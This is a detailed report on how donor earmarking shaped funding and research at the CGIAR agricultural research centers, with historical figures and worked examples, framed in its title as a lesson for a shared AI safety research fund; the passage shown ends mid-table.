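# Restricted and Unrestricted Donor Funding in the CGIAR, and What It Suggests for a Shared AI Safety Research Fund

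## What is the CGIAR, and when is a grant to it restricted?

The CGIAR is a partnership between a group of agricultural research centers and the governments, development banks and foundations that pay for them. It began in 1971 as the Consultative Group on International Agricultural Research, and the initials are now its name. Researchers at the centers breed crop varieties, keep seed collections and study livestock, fisheries, water and food policy, mostly to benefit farmers in poor countries. Two of the oldest centers, the International Rice Research Institute (IRRI) in the Philippines and the International Maize and Wheat Improvement Center (CIMMYT) in Mexico, bred many of the high-yielding cereals behind the Green Revolution of the 1960s and 1970s.

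Each center is a separate legal entity with its own charter, board and accounts. For example, a 1985 act of the Sri Lankan parliament established the International Water Management Institute (IWMI) in Colombo, and its charter makes it an autonomous organization, according to IWMI's *Financial Statements for the year ended December 31, 2025*. The centers differ considerably in size. In 2023, CIMMYT had revenue of $132 million and AfricaRice, the smallest, had $15 million, according to the CGIAR financial report for that year. Common rules bind a center only with its cooperation. After the central board endorsed the CGIAR's shared framework of internal rules in November 2025, the centers' own boards took it up for approval (CGIAR, 2025).

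The funders meet in the System Council, called the CGIAR Council since 15 June 2026, which approves the budget for donors' pooled money. CGIAR's *Chair's Summary* (2026) of the Council's June meeting lists 24 voting members: fifteen countries, the World Bank, the African Development Bank, the European Commission, the Gates Foundation, and five seats for regions such as South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa. A small central body, the System Organization, sits between the Council and the centers. According to the CGIAR, its board now consists of the chairs of all the center boards and six independent members, so the centers hold most of the votes. CGIAR (2025) reported to the Council that the System Organization had $57.5 million available in 2024. That was between 5 and 6 percent of what the whole system took in.

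The total was $1,050 million in 2024, the latest year for which the CGIAR (2025) has published one, up from $902 million in 2023 for the same thirteen centers. An older figure of $870 million for 2023 leaves out one center that joined the shared agreement late that year. The CGIAR's finance staff calculate these totals by adding up the separately audited accounts of the centers and the System Organization and subtracting payments between centers.

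### A shared genebank and the temptation not to pay

A genebank is a store of seeds and other plant material. Its staff keep each sample alive, record where it came from and send some of it to breeders who ask. The CGIAR's genebanks hold about 700,000 such samples, and the international genebanks together, the CGIAR's among them, sent out more than 80,000 in 2024, according to the Crop Trust's *Annual Report 2024*. A breeder in Kenya who receives a drought-resistant sorghum leaves no less of it for a breeder in India, because the genebank can regrow the seed. Once the useful trait is in a variety that farmers grow, it spreads across borders whether or not their governments ever paid for the collection. Economists call something with these two properties a public good, and a global one if the whole world can use it. (A genebank could of course turn away requests from countries that don't contribute.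 It would then be failing at most of what it is for.)

A made-up example shows why it is hard to get countries to pay for such a thing. Suppose twenty countries can each put $1 million into a genebank, and every million spent yields $3 million of benefit, spread evenly over the twenty. If all of them pay, each gets $3 million in benefits. If one country keeps its money, its benefits fall only to $2.85 million and it still has the $1 million, so it ends up $850,000 better off than if it had paid. Every other country has the same incentive to free ride, which means benefiting from the others' contributions without paying. If they all do, the genebank gets no funding.

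Real donors to the CGIAR are in a slightly different position, since most of the benefit goes to farmers in other countries. The Norwegian government's money buys progress against hunger abroad, but Norway gets the same progress if Germany pays, so each donor is still tempted to let others pay. That temptation clearly isn't overwhelming, since donors provide most of a billion dollars a year. We should still expect them to provide too little, and the CGIAR's impact figures are at least consistent with that. One study it cites put the gains from 19 crops and related farming methods that the CGIAR supported at $47 billion a year between 2016 and 2020. Those gains rest on decades of earlier breeding, so dividing them by a single year's budget would not give a rate of return.

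Some donors also free ride on the cost of running the system. CGIAR slides from October 2023 list "No free riders" among the principles for a new funding model, and CGIAR's *FMRG Update* (2024), from a working group that the System Council requested, repeats it. The main safeguard is a levy called the Cost Sharing Percentage, which takes 2% of nearly every contribution, including grants that never pass through the common fund. The levy doesn't cover the full cost. In the pooled budget for 2026, CGIAR (2025) put the System Organization and the independent advisory bodies at about $39 million, excluding special projects with their own grants. The levy brings in $13.7 million and other central income $5.3 million. The remaining $20 million or so has to come from contributions that donors left unrestricted for the whole system. Those donors therefore pay part of the shortfall on top of their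 2%, while a donor that funds only a single project pays just the 2%.

### Four degrees of restriction

Donors can give to the CGIAR through a common fund, for which the World Bank acts as trustee, or directly to a center. The common fund has numbered channels called Windows. Direct grants from one donor to one center go by the name of bilateral funding. What matters more than the channel is how much the donor decides in advance:

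| What the donor fixes | Who decides the rest | Usual channel |
|---|---|---|
| Only that the money goes to the CGIAR's agreed research portfolio | The Council, then program leaders | Window 1 |
| The research program | The program's leaders | Window 2 |
| The center | The center's management | Window 3 or a bilateral grant |
| The project, with its place, outputs and end date | The project's scientists, on method | Window 3 or a bilateral grant |

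Suppose a government wants to give $1 million to help farmers through droughts. If it gives through Window 1, the money may go to drought-tolerant maize, fish ponds or seed storage, and the government is one voice among many in deciding which. Through Window 2, it can choose a program on sustainable farming, but the people who run the program choose the crops, countries and centers. An unrestricted grant to CIMMYT would let that center's director spend the money on breeding or a new greenhouse. With a project grant, the government might specify three years of maize trials in Zambia and the number of varieties to test, leaving the scientists to decide little beyond how to run the trials.

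In 2024, according to the CGIAR, 34% of the system's revenue came through Window 1, 25% through Window 3 and 37% from bilateral grants, with the rest from other income. These shares don't correspond exactly to the four degrees. Window 2 was closed from 2022 to 2024, and during those years donors could designate Window 1 money for a particular research initiative, so the 34% includes both free money and program money. Window 3 money goes to a center the donor picks, but the CGIAR describes it as funding for projects that funders define with partners. Free grants to a center, the third row of the table, have become rare, and IWMI recorded none in 2024 or 2025.

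A grant to one program is also not obviously freer than a grant to one center. A sketch headed "One idea" in the October 2023 slides ranks money for the system first, followed by money for a science area, for initiatives, and for a center. A line marked "SC weighting" assigns them weights from 4x down to 1x, presumably to give donors more influence in the System Council if they restrict their money less. That order makes sense for the central managers, because money for a program can still move between centers, but a center's director would rank an unrestricted grant to the center first.

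### Free for the system, restricted for the center

The same disagreement applies to the word "unrestricted". The pooled budget for 2026 assumes $104.1 million in Window 1 contributions, about a tenth of what the whole system received in 2024. The Genebanks Accelerator (an "accelerator" is a service that supports all the research programs) receives an agreed amount reserved for it. Three other accelerators, for training, digital tools and gender equality, receive enough to do their basic work. The nine remaining programs receive shares in proportion to the effect that planners expect each to have had by 2040. Each program's leaders then choose countries, outputs and partners, and the CGIAR's Executive Managing Director approves the resulting plan and budget. A center receives its part only after these steps.

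By then the money carries obligations. The funding agreements for Windows 1 and 2 include standard contract terms and require technical reports from the centers, in a format that the CGIAR (2025) has fixed for 2025–30. The donor let the Council choose how to use the money, and the Council's choice binds the center.

IWMI, a CGIAR center, counts a grant as unrestricted if the donor transfers it unconditionally, and as restricted if the institute has to do something in return. All of its $48.5 million in grants for 2025 was restricted, including $15.3 million from Windows 1 and 2. Window 2 was closed in 2024, so the $24.1 million that IWMI entered under "Windows 1 & 2" that year was in effect Window 1 money, and IWMI still booked all of it as restricted. In 2025 the institute could freely spend only about $2.2 million in financial and other income, plus whatever it chose to draw from its reserves.

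Even the CGIAR System Organization, the central body, treats its Window 1 money as restricted. In 2024 it recorded $57.0 million from the pooled windows as restricted and had $49,000 in unrestricted grants. Its managers also can't move the money at will, because the Council has approved a budget for it.

The accounting test probably overstates how tightly Window 1 money binds a center, because it treats a broad program plan the same as a contract for one set of field trials. Centers also help to write the plans. IWMI takes part in eleven of the thirteen programs and accelerators, some of its researchers help to lead them, and its director general belongs to the leadership group that endorses the plans before approval. Still, the complaint about inflexible money has some basis beyond accounting. The 2024 report from IFPRI, the center that studies food policy, attributes "serious challenges"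 in financing research to a lack of flexible funding, in a year when the institute's project revenue grew by $11 million to $121 million.

This largely explains why two official statements seem to contradict each other. In the October 2023 slides they presented to the System Council, CGIAR staff wrote "There is no unrestricted funding" and called this unusual for an organization of such size and complexity. In June 2026 Renaud Seligmann, the Council's chair, wrote in his summary that setting priorities requires flexible money, and described Window 1 as "unrestricted funding" that would remain central to the CGIAR's work.

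In 2023 donors could designate Window 1 money for an initiative of their choice, so it was only loosely "unrestricted". For 2025 the CGIAR brought back Window 2 for money tied to programs and redefined Window 1 so that its money for programs is untied. Donors may still designate Window 1 money for certain system-wide functions. Seligmann's wording was therefore more accurate in 2026 than it would have been in 2023.

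But the change of rules can't be the whole explanation, because the CGIAR used the word both ways when describing the same year. In its 2023 financial report, it describes Window 1 as made up of "unrestricted contributions", and then explains how funders may direct some of them to initiatives that match their interests. More importantly, the writers had different freedoms in mind. Seligmann was writing for the Council, whose members can shift Window 1 money from one program to another. The slides were about costs that fit into no program: speculative research, new buildings and equipment, doctoral students, and reorganization. According to the slides, the funding model of the time had no clear formal way to pay for students or infrastructure, and the CGIAR couldn't cover the other costs directly or consistently. A center's director who wants to try an idea outside the program plans has the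 same problem, and must find a donor for it or pay from the center's reserves and its small free income.

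## How did restricted money overtake unrestricted money between 1971 and 2007?

The CGIAR's first donors decided not to pool their money. In the late 1960s the Ford and Rockefeller foundations were paying for four agricultural research centers, in the Philippines, Mexico, Nigeria and Colombia, which were starting to need more than the two foundations could give. In 1969 Robert McNamara, the president of the World Bank, wrote to the heads of two United Nations agencies to suggest a consortium, an international research fund or a similar body to support such research. The donors who met in Washington in May 1971 formed a looser group, which had no charter or legal personality and whose members paid the centers directly.

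Selçuk Özgediz, a CGIAR insider for 27 years who later wrote a history of the organization, summarizes the arrangement in four principles. Members decided by consensus. Each donor made its own funding decisions, without quotas, pooling or compulsory overhead payments, a freedom that CGIAR documents call donor sovereignty. Each center kept its own board. Because most donor representatives weren't scientists, a Technical Advisory Committee of independent researchers advised them on priorities and which centers to support.

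CGIAR (1993), a paper by the group's secretariat, explains how a center got its money. Every five to ten years the center wrote a strategy, which it turned into a five-year program and budget. The technical committee compared the program with the group's priorities and sent its recommendations to the donors, who endorsed them as a group. Each year the center also submitted a work program and budget, which the committee checked against the five-year program. After that check, donors announced at their annual meeting how much they would give and to which centers. The group's endorsement did not oblige any donor to pay. Centers had to start the year's work before they knew what they would receive, and they adjusted as pledges turned into payments.

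The approved work was a center's "core program". A donor and a center could also agree on "complementary" projects, which the technical committee checked only for conflicts with the core. These labels described the work, not the terms of the money. Donors also restricted part of their core contributions to particular programs, so core funding in the older documents is a somewhat larger category than unrestricted funding.

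The secretariat thought the founders had made an "ingenious choice" in not requiring donors to pay for the priorities they agreed on. This made agreement easier, and the group needed very little central staff. But it also let a donor vote for a program and then decline to fund it.

### The World Bank as donor of last resort

Because each donor chose what to fund, some approved programs were bound to attract too little money. The World Bank gave its whole contribution without restrictions and let the secretariat use it to fill these gaps, so people in the system called the Bank the "donor of last resort". This was an unusual commitment for a lender. According to a World Bank review of its grants, the CGIAR received the first substantial grant the Bank made, apart from transfers to its own fund for the poorest countries.

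The secretariat applied a formula and had no discretion. It subtracted other donors' contributions to a center's core program from the center's approved core budget and paid the difference from the Bank's money, up to 25% of that budget. If a center reached the limit three years in a row, its limit fell to 15% over the next three years. The Bank guaranteed 10%, and later 15%, of core needs across the whole system.

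This worked well while funding was growing. Centers could start work before donors had confirmed their pledges, and the Bank's money also protected them when exchange rates moved between a pledge and its payment. But the formula discouraged centers from raising core money. Suppose a center has an approved core budget of $20 million and other donors contribute $16 million, so the Bank adds $4 million. If the director persuades Germany to give another $1 million for the core program, the Bank's share falls to $3 million and the center still has $20 million. If Germany pays $1 million for a complementary project instead, the Bank still gives $4 million and the center has $21 million. The director would therefore prefer the project, as would a donor that wants results it can call its own.

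By 1993 the Bank's money no longer covered every gap, so a center that raised more core money would probably have lost less than a dollar of Bank money for each dollar raised. Centers still had an incentive to favor complementary funding over core funding. This hurt the system as a whole, because the Bank's total contribution matched only core funding. As centers moved work into complementary projects, the system could claim less from the Bank, and the secretariat feared that the system could not draw the full amount that year.

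The CGIAR secretariat saw other problems with the formula. Donors could jointly approve an ineffective program, individually refuse to pay for it, and leave the Bank to fund it. If a donor shifted its grant to steer a center toward new work, the Bank might end up paying for the old work. Donors that supported the core program also resented those that paid mainly for their own projects and used the system for free.

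### From rapid growth to stagnation

In its first decade the CGIAR had little reason to worry about any of this. Donors gave $21 million in 1972 and $141 million in 1980, and the number of centers rose from four to thirteen. Then growth slowed. The longest series of growth rates comes from Weltagrarbericht's *Changes in the Organization and Institutions of AKST and Consequences for Development*, part of an assessment of agricultural knowledge, science and technology (the AKST of the title). The restricted shares come from World Bank's *The CGIAR at 31* (2003), an evaluation by a department that reports to the Bank's directors and not to its managers. For later years, Beintema and Echeverría, in *Evolution of CGIAR Funding*, a note from 2020, used the CGIAR's financial reports to track spending. The sources measure slightly different things:

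| Years | Figure | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| 1971–82 | +14.3% a year | Spending, after inflation |
| 1985–91 | +1.4% a year | Spending, apparently after inflation |
| 1992–2001 | −1.8% a year | Donors' contributions, after inflation (+0.7% before it) |
| 1992 and 2001 | 36% and 57% | Restricted share of contributions, as the CGIAR classified them |
| Early 2000s | +6.1% a year | Budget; the source doesn't state whether this is after inflation |
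| 2006–14 | At least +9% a year | Spending, after inflation; calculated from a total that more than doubled |

The World Bank's evaluators found that most of the rise in the restricted share, from 36% to 57%, came after 1998. The share must therefore have been below 47% in 1998 and overtaken the unrestricted share within the next three years.

The figures for the early 2000s are harder to reconcile. Beintema and Echeverría describe more than a decade of slow growth before 2006, which doesn't fit well with a rate of 6.1% a year. The faster rate may include inflation, and the dollar's fall after 2002 would also have raised the dollar value of European contributions. Spending was rising by 2007, and in 2008 the centers spent $545 million in 2011 prices. Beintema and Echeverría don't give a restricted share for 2002–07. They describe a long shift from unrestricted support for institutions to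 projects with end dates, so it seems unlikely that unrestricted money regained its lead. But the 57% is an earlier figure and may not match the share in 2007.

The CGIAR was taking on more work while its budget stagnated. By the end of the 1970s it had added livestock, farming systems, water management and food policy to its original crops. Forestry and agroforestry followed around 1990, then fisheries, and by 2003 there were sixteen centers. Elven and Krishnan (2018), in *Estimating Historical CGIAR Research Investments*, found that research to increase productivity fell from 74% of spending in 1972–76 to 35% in 2002–06. In 2015 dollars, spending on this research rose from $141 million in 1972–76 to $343 million in 1987–91, then fell to $187 million in 2002–06. So the new subjects initially added to the older work, and began to displace it when the total budget stopped growing. The CGIAR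 redefined its spending categories several times, so small changes in this series are unreliable, but the fall of nearly half after 1987–91 is probably real.

Aid to agriculture was shrinking at the same time. According to Weltagrarbericht, aid for agricultural research in the late 1990s was only 35% of its late-1980s level after inflation, and agriculture's share of World Bank lending fell from 25% in the mid-1980s to 10% in 2000. Beintema and Echeverría calculated that the United States, the CGIAR's largest donor, provided 26% of its funding in the 1980s and 15% in the 1990s. Because the CGIAR's budget was roughly flat after inflation, this drop equaled about a tenth of the centers' income.

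The donors that stayed were under pressure to show their own taxpayers what the money had bought. The secretariat noted in 1993 that this pressure was bringing donors closer to particular centers, and that some donors wanted quick products and disliked basic research. Some insisted that their grants not count as core funding, in case that implied a promise to keep funding. The World Bank's evaluators added that plant breeding had become unpopular with voters in some donor countries, who associated it with the environmental damage of the Green Revolution. Environmental groups were also growing more influential, particularly around the 1992 United Nations conference in Rio de Janeiro. Donors also asked the international centers to do local work in place of poor countries' own research institutes where those had weakened.

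### The crisis of 1993 and the matching rule

In 1993 the United States and other donors cut their contributions for domestic reasons, and the resulting crisis forced the CGIAR to reconsider the World Bank's role. The secretariat had compared two main alternatives to having the Bank fill funding gaps. If the Bank matched what centers raised for their core programs, and its share of the total stayed at 15%, a center would receive about 17.65 cents for each dollar it raised. If the Bank became a "donor of first resort", every center would receive 15 cents for each dollar of its approved core budget before other donors committed anything. The secretariat preferred to pay most of the money in advance and keep a small reserve for emergencies.

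The Bank switched to a matching formula, and the members widened the definition of the CGIAR's "agreed research agenda". The old core program was mostly research with international benefits. The wider agenda also included donor-funded work that the technical committee had considered less important, much of it closer to local farmers' needs. A timeline in the annexes to the World Bank evaluation dates both changes to 1995.

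The secretariat had proposed to match only core money, so the two changes together went well beyond its proposal. Under the old rule, if a donor gave $1 million to a center with a funding gap, the center could lose up to $1 million of the Bank's money if the grant was for core work, but would lose nothing if it was for a project outside the core. Under matching at the rate in the secretariat's example, the center would gain about $176,500 from the Bank in either case, provided that the project now counted as part of the agenda. The reform removed the penalty for raising core money, as intended, but gave centers no reason to prefer unrestricted money to restricted money.

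Matching also ended the Bank's practice of funding work that the group had approved but donors had neglected. The Bank now added money where donors had already put theirs, whether or not the work was a shared priority, so a center that donors liked got more from the Bank as well. The CGIAR secretariat had warned in 1993 that using all of the Bank's money for matching would destroy the system's capacity to function as "an integrated funding entity".

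It is uncertain how much the new rule contributed to the rise in restricted money. The rule took effect around 1995, but most of the rise came after 1998. A delay of a few years is plausible, since centers need time to find project donors and existing grants have to run out, but the rise may also have had other causes.

### Did earmarking cause the stagnation?

Earmarking is a poor explanation for how the CGIAR's money troubles began. Growth had already fallen to 1.4% a year in the second half of the 1980s, and in 1992, just before the crisis, restricted money was still only 36% of contributions. Earmarking could in principle have caused such troubles, because a donor that sees others paying for favorite projects has less reason to support the common program.

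The size of the changes points the same way. Set total contributions in 1992 at 100, of which 36 were restricted and 64 unrestricted. A fall of 1.8% a year leaves about 85 in 2001, of which 48 were restricted and 37 unrestricted. Unrestricted money therefore fell by 27 while restricted money rose by only 12. Even if every new restricted dollar had come from a donor that simply tied a grant it used to give freely, this would explain less than half of the loss. The rest was unrestricted money that left and that nothing replaced. (Some of it may have left because donors were annoyed with one another's earmarking. The American cuts, at least, had domestic causes.)

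There is better evidence that the shortage encouraged earmarking. When core funding didn't keep up with demand for the centers' work, they started new activities as special projects, even when these clearly belonged in the core. ICRISAT, the center for crops of the semi-arid tropics, paid for most of the construction of its Sahelian branch this way, and IITA, the center in Nigeria, did the same for its biological control program. The Bank's gap-filling formula also made special projects more attractive, because it didn't reduce a center's payment for having them.

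Shrinking aid budgets and demand for visible results could also have produced both trends without either trend causing the other. An aid agency that has to defend a smaller budget may well give less and attach more conditions. This seems the most likely starting point for the 1990s, and the centers' need for money would then have made them readier to accept the conditions.

Earmarking may even have kept total contributions from falling further. The secretariat suggested in 1993 that donors' freedom to choose might explain why they continued to support the CGIAR after aid budgets came under pressure in the mid-1980s. It also expected that donors barred from funding work outside the core program would take their money elsewhere. Trends in other aid are consistent with this. Aid for agricultural research lost about two thirds of its real value between the late 1980s and the late 1990s, while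 contributions to the CGIAR fell by about 15% between 1992 and 2001. But the CGIAR also had its reputation from the Green Revolution, and many donors would presumably have stayed under stricter rules. Nobody at the time had a good way to tell the two explanations apart, and the secretariat itself noted that it can be hard to establish whether a contribution is new money.

The budget began growing again in the 2000s without any known return to unrestricted funding. So earmarking didn't prevent growth, though it may have affected the research.

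### Reforms without a common fund

Ismail Serageldin, a World Bank official who became the CGIAR's chairman in 1994, started a reform he called a renewal. That July he appointed a panel to study governance and long-term finance, and its chair submitted the report, CGIAR (1994), on 30 September. Ministers meeting in Lucerne the following year reaffirmed their support and endorsed a focus on poverty, food security and sustainability. The World Bank provided $20 million in emergency money. GRAIN (1995), a campaign group critical of the CGIAR, complained soon afterwards that the meeting had agreed on no firm proposals, only "cosmetic generalities" about governance. GRAIN was mainly concerned with the influence of farmers and poor countries, but its complaint also applies to the finances. The renewal stabilized the CGIAR's finances, and its lasting changes were the matching rule and the wider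 agenda, which made restricted money easier for centers to accept.

In 1998 the Canadian diplomat Maurice Strong led the first review of the whole system in 17 years. His panel recommended a central legal entity, partly so that the CGIAR could handle patents and negotiate with companies, but the members rejected the idea. In 2000 the centers' directors and board chairs proposed a looser federation, again with a central board and legal status. The members had conflicting interests, and the consensus rule in effect gave each of them a veto, so this proposal failed too.

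The next chairman, Ian Johnson, obtained more modest changes. The CGIAR set up an executive council and a system office, converted the technical committee into a Science Council, and launched the Challenge Programs, in which centers worked with outside partners on a major topic. The programs were meant to organize research by problem instead of by center and to attract new money. The ETC Group, an advocacy organization, claimed that World Bank officials had privately offered to move $15–20 million of the Bank's usual $50 million into the programs, and that other donors had hinted they might do the same. If so, part of the centers' scarce unrestricted income would have become program money without any increase in the total. The claim is weak evidence of what the Bank went on to do, because it rests on an opponent's report of private remarks. The right test for such a program is whether donors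 pay for it with money they weren't already giving.

Hayami, Lipton and Mule, outside advisers to the World Bank's evaluation, reported in *The CGIAR at 31* that some candidates for Challenge Programs had raised restricted money before the scientific council reviewed them. A review at that stage is unlikely to change priorities, because rejecting a program also means giving up its funding.

### What the World Bank's evaluators concluded

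The economist Uma Lele led the evaluation, which the World Bank published in 2003 and revised in 2004. Her team praised the CGIAR's work on crop productivity but strongly criticized its funding. Her team thought the matching rule, the wider agenda and growing restrictions had together turned a system led by science into one led by donors. The technical committee still set priorities but had lost most of its influence over where the money went. Donors' separate choices also didn't add up to a program of global public goods, as centers moved toward services for particular countries and regions.

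The evaluators wanted the World Bank to lead an effort "at the highest level" to reverse the trend, with clear targets for a larger unrestricted share. They told the Bank to stop matching and to spend its own contribution on priorities set by a strong Science Council. They also recommended that the CGIAR adopt a written charter and add no more Challenge Programs until it had reviewed the two already approved and assessed its priorities.

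The Bank's managers accepted most of the recommendations, but said the CGIAR had already carried out or planned many of them. They agreed that restricted grants had drawn some centers away from their core research. But they thought it too sweeping to call the CGIAR less focused, because it had moved into natural resource management on the advice of expert panels and with the full support of its donors. This objection is fair, since a broader agenda can be a deliberate choice, and the change in what the centers studied doesn't by itself show that earmarking diverted them. A committee of the Bank's directors similarly distinguished restricted funding from general requirements, such as giving priority to Africa, that may suit development needs well.

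Hayami and colleagues went further than the evaluators. They considered a substantial shift to unrestricted funding the most important recommendation, and thought restriction was a major cause of almost all of the CGIAR's main problems. The chronology doesn't support them on at least one of those problems, the shortage of money. Their explanation of why the situation persisted is more convincing. They compared it to a "tragedy of the commons", in which people acting in their own interest ruin something they share. Each donor tied money to its own aims, each center went after that money, and the common strategy suffered.

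Hayami and colleagues proposed a bargain in which donors would give up direct control over much of their money in return for independent scientific advice, allocations based on that advice and regular evaluation of the results. Centers would lose some opportunities to lobby individual donors, but they would spend less time managing grants and have more freedom to follow promising research within the agreed strategy. Hayami and colleagues expected most donors and scientists to gain overall. They conceded that donors who gave mainly to serve national interests would lose, as would scientists whose projects depended on donor money with no link to strategic research or development results. Every member of the group had a veto, so the bargain needed the consent of some of the people it would hurt. The Bank's managers didn't want to slow the reforms already under way or change their direction much,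 but they agreed to press the main donors to reconsider a legal entity that would oversee the system and allocate its funds.

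## What did earmarking do to the centers' research?

Tying money to projects can affect research in two ways. Scientists may get less done with the same budget because they spend more of it on managing grants, or they may work on things the center would not have chosen. Critics of the CGIAR's funding complain about both.

The most direct evidence comes from the CGIAR Research Programs (CRPs), which ran from 2011 to 2021. Several centers worked together in each program and funded it with both pooled money from Windows 1 and 2 and their own project grants, so evaluators could observe both kinds of funding in the same program. *Synthesis and Lessons Learned from 15 CRP Evaluations* (Birner and Byerlee, 2016) summarizes the evaluations of the 15 original programs. *Synthesis of Learning from a Decade of CGIAR Research Programs* (Holderness, Howard et al., 2021) draws on 47 evaluations and reviews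 from both phases of the programs. Both syntheses rely on other evaluators' reports, which are based largely on expert judgment, staff surveys and publication counts. They describe the problems managers and scientists had but rarely quantify them.

### Many small grants

Every grant needs a proposal, a budget, a contract and reports, and this work doesn't shrink in proportion to the grant. For example, if a scientist spent eight weeks winning and reporting on each grant, whatever its size, raising $2 million would take eight weeks as one grant and eighty weeks as ten grants of $200,000, not counting the proposals that donors turn down. The centers had several thousand projects among them, and the 2009 reform that laid the groundwork for the joint programs was partly meant to reduce the cost of managing these projects, according to Holderness and colleagues.

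When pooled money fell short, program managers went back to negotiating many small projects. Scientists who led these projects reported first to their donors, in the donors' formats and timetables, and then again to the program. The managers often lacked even basic information about the projects that centers had counted towards their programs.

Pooled funding also created administrative work. Evaluators of five programs had serious concerns about the CGIAR's plans for measuring results, including how much reporting researchers would have to do. Running a program across several centers also took extra managers, travel and meetings, and Birner and Byerlee thought the reform had raised administrative costs overall. Evaluators of two programs, on nutrition and on forests, judged that the benefits of working together outweighed these costs, but they didn't measure either. Funding a center through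 many small grants is probably wasteful, but replacing them with a share in a pooled program saves only part of the administrative cost.

### Short grants for slow research

Breeding a new wheat variety commonly takes about a decade, because breeders have to cross parent plants, select among the offspring over several generations and test the best ones in different places. Farmers then have to get the seed. Holderness and colleagues cite estimates that a successful pilot needs another 15 years or more to spread widely enough to have lasting social and economic effects. A center funded by three-year grants would need at least five in a row for that last stage alone. If a grant comes late, the center may lose trained staff or a season of trials. Each new proposal also has to promise results the donor can report within three years.

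The clearest signs of harm were in laboratories and other facilities, which donors were reluctant to fund through project grants. Evaluators of the programs on nutrition, on livestock and fish, and on water all worried about the lack of long-term investment. Good facilities mostly came from earlier spending by the centers. A center can neglect its laboratories for several years before its research suffers, so evaluators who visited two to four years into a program probably missed some of the damage.

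Holderness and colleagues also regret the end of three programs that studied whole farming systems in the humid tropics, in drylands, and in river deltas and other wet areas. These programs had trouble attracting project donors and didn't get a second phase, but lack of money may not be the whole reason. In the program on wet areas, fewer than a third of the researchers had doctoral training, and managers had spread them over too many subjects and sites. Its science advisers had criticized its plans from the start, so some donors may have had good reason not to fund it.

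Pooled money was often less dependable than project money. The CGIAR allocated it one year at a time, and its central office sometimes announced cuts well into the year, after centers had committed the funds. Several evaluation teams concluded that project grants had become the more stable "core" of the programs. Short grants and restricted grants are therefore different problems. A ten-year grant restricted to wheat breeding suits a breeder much better than unrestricted money that may be cut mid-year.

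### Drift towards what donors will fund

Earmarking can change a center's research without an order from the donor. Scientists need to pay their teams, so they write proposals on subjects that donors will fund, and over the years the center hires people who know those subjects.

Birner and Byerlee found signs of such drift in the great majority of the evaluations. Project grants with short-term targets had pushed programs towards work that a country's own research institutes or farm advisers would normally do. Several programs trained farmers, often tens of thousands of them. Training helps the farmers who attend, whereas a better method of breeding maize can help every country that grows it. The CGIAR also seemed to be spending too little on monitoring diseases of rice and wheat, one of the clearest global public goods in agricultural research.

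Project donors also paid more attention to poor farmers than to poor consumers. These groups can need different research. Cheap food for cities depends on higher yields on good land, where farmers grow a surplus, but many of the poorest farmers work bad land and eat most of what they grow. Staff in the rice, wheat, maize and livestock programs all recognized this tension, but most of their activities, especially the bilateral projects, favored the farmers.

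The evaluators of the maize and wheat programs nevertheless found few projects that didn't fit the programs' intended outcomes. The fit was worse in the forest and water programs. This is weak reassurance, because the intended outcomes were as broad as less rural poverty and more secure food supplies, and almost any competent farm project would fit them. A stricter test is whether the program's scientists would have chosen the same projects with unrestricted money, but the evaluators didn't ask that. Some of the local work was defensible, because where national institutes are weak, as in much of Africa, an international center may have to do part of their job if it wants anyone to use its research.

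### How project work uses up free money

Besides its own scientists and field trials, a project uses buildings, electricity, accountants and data systems that it shares with the rest of the center. These shared expenses are called indirect costs, and donors often don't pay them in full.

An invented center has $10 million in unrestricted money and does $30 million of project work. Its indirect costs are 20% of the project work, or $6 million. Its project donors pay only 12%, or $3.6 million. The center has to find the other $2.4 million, and it can only take it from the unrestricted money, because every other dollar belongs to a project. This uses up 24% of the free money before the center has paid for any research of its own. The gap grows with the amount of project work:

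| Project work | Indirect costs (20%) | Donors pay (12%) | Gap | Share of the $10m in free money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30m | $6.0m | $3.6m | $2.4m | 24% |
| $60m | $12.0m | $7.2m | $4.8m | 48% |
| $125m | $25.0m | $15.0m | $10.0m | 100% |

Each additional $1 million of project work uses up $80,000 of the center's unrestricted money. A director who wins a $5 million grant therefore has $400,000 less to spend on the center's own ideas, even though the center has grown. Donors who give unrestricted money subsidize those who don't, as they do with the CGIAR's central costs.

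The example assumes that indirect costs rise in step with project work, which isn't always true in the short run. If a center has half-empty laboratories, a new project may add only 10% in indirect costs, and a donor that pays 12% leaves the center slightly better off. But the center will eventually have to replace the laboratories, and a rate that covers only running costs such as electricity won't pay for that.

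Evaluators saw this drain in the programs on forests, grain legumes and policy, where centers used some of their pooled money to pay the overheads of bilateral projects. Birner and Byerlee don't report how much, and the centers also used pooled money for other things, so the real drain could be much smaller or larger than in the example. Of the four mechanisms, this one needs the least evidence about motives, because it follows from the arithmetic whenever donors pay less than their projects cost.

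### When an earmark changes nothing

The share of restricted money can be a poor guide to how much donors have changed the research. Suppose a center has $10 million and wants to spend $3 million on drought-tolerant maize, $4 million on crop diseases and $3 million on its seed collection. A donor that used to give $2 million without restrictions now requires that its grant go to maize. The director spends that $2 million on maize, adds $1 million of unrestricted money, and spends the remaining $7 million on the other two subjects as planned. The center does the same research as before, even though the donor can show that its grant went to maize.

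In this case the center has absorbed the earmark. It can do so as long as the earmark is no larger than what it would have spent on the subject anyway. A larger earmark binds, meaning that it changes what the center does:

| Terms of the $10m | Maize | Diseases | Seed collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| All free | $3m | $4m | $3m |
| $2m tied to maize, $8m free | $3m | $4m | $3m |
| $5m tied to maize, $5m free | $5m | $3m | $2m |
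| $5m tied to maize, $4m to diseases, $1m to seeds | $5m | $4m | $1m |

In the third row, the center spends $2 million more on maize than it wanted, and the director has to decide where to cut. In the last row, the center has no unrestricted money left, so each subject gets what donors gave it. Every earmark binds, even the small one for seeds, because the center can no longer add to it. The research would match the center's own plan only if the donors happened to choose the same amounts.

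Absorption works less well in practice. A center asked for "maize research" probably does it already, but a center asked for three years of trials in two districts of Zambia may not. Centers can also move money between subjects more easily than staff, since a plant breeder can't easily do an economist's work. Some donors check that a center hasn't withdrawn its own money from the subject. Even an absorbed earmark adds reporting and indirect costs.

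If this is right, earmarking should do little damage at first and much more as unrestricted money runs out. In 1992, when restricted money was 36% of contributions, many centers could presumably have absorbed most of their earmarks. They had less room to do so in 2001, when the share was 57%, and a center such as IWMI, with no unrestricted grants at all in 2025, has very little. The percentages are averages, so a center that few donors liked could have run short of unrestricted money much earlier.

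### What the centers spent their money on

The long fall in the share of spending on productivity, from 74% in 1972–76 to 35% in 2002–06, is the figure that critics of earmarking would most like to use. Productivity research covers more than breeding, however. Elven and Krishnan give a finer breakdown for 2001, near the end of the period:

| Subject | Share of spending, 2001 |
|---|---|
| Breeding | 18% |
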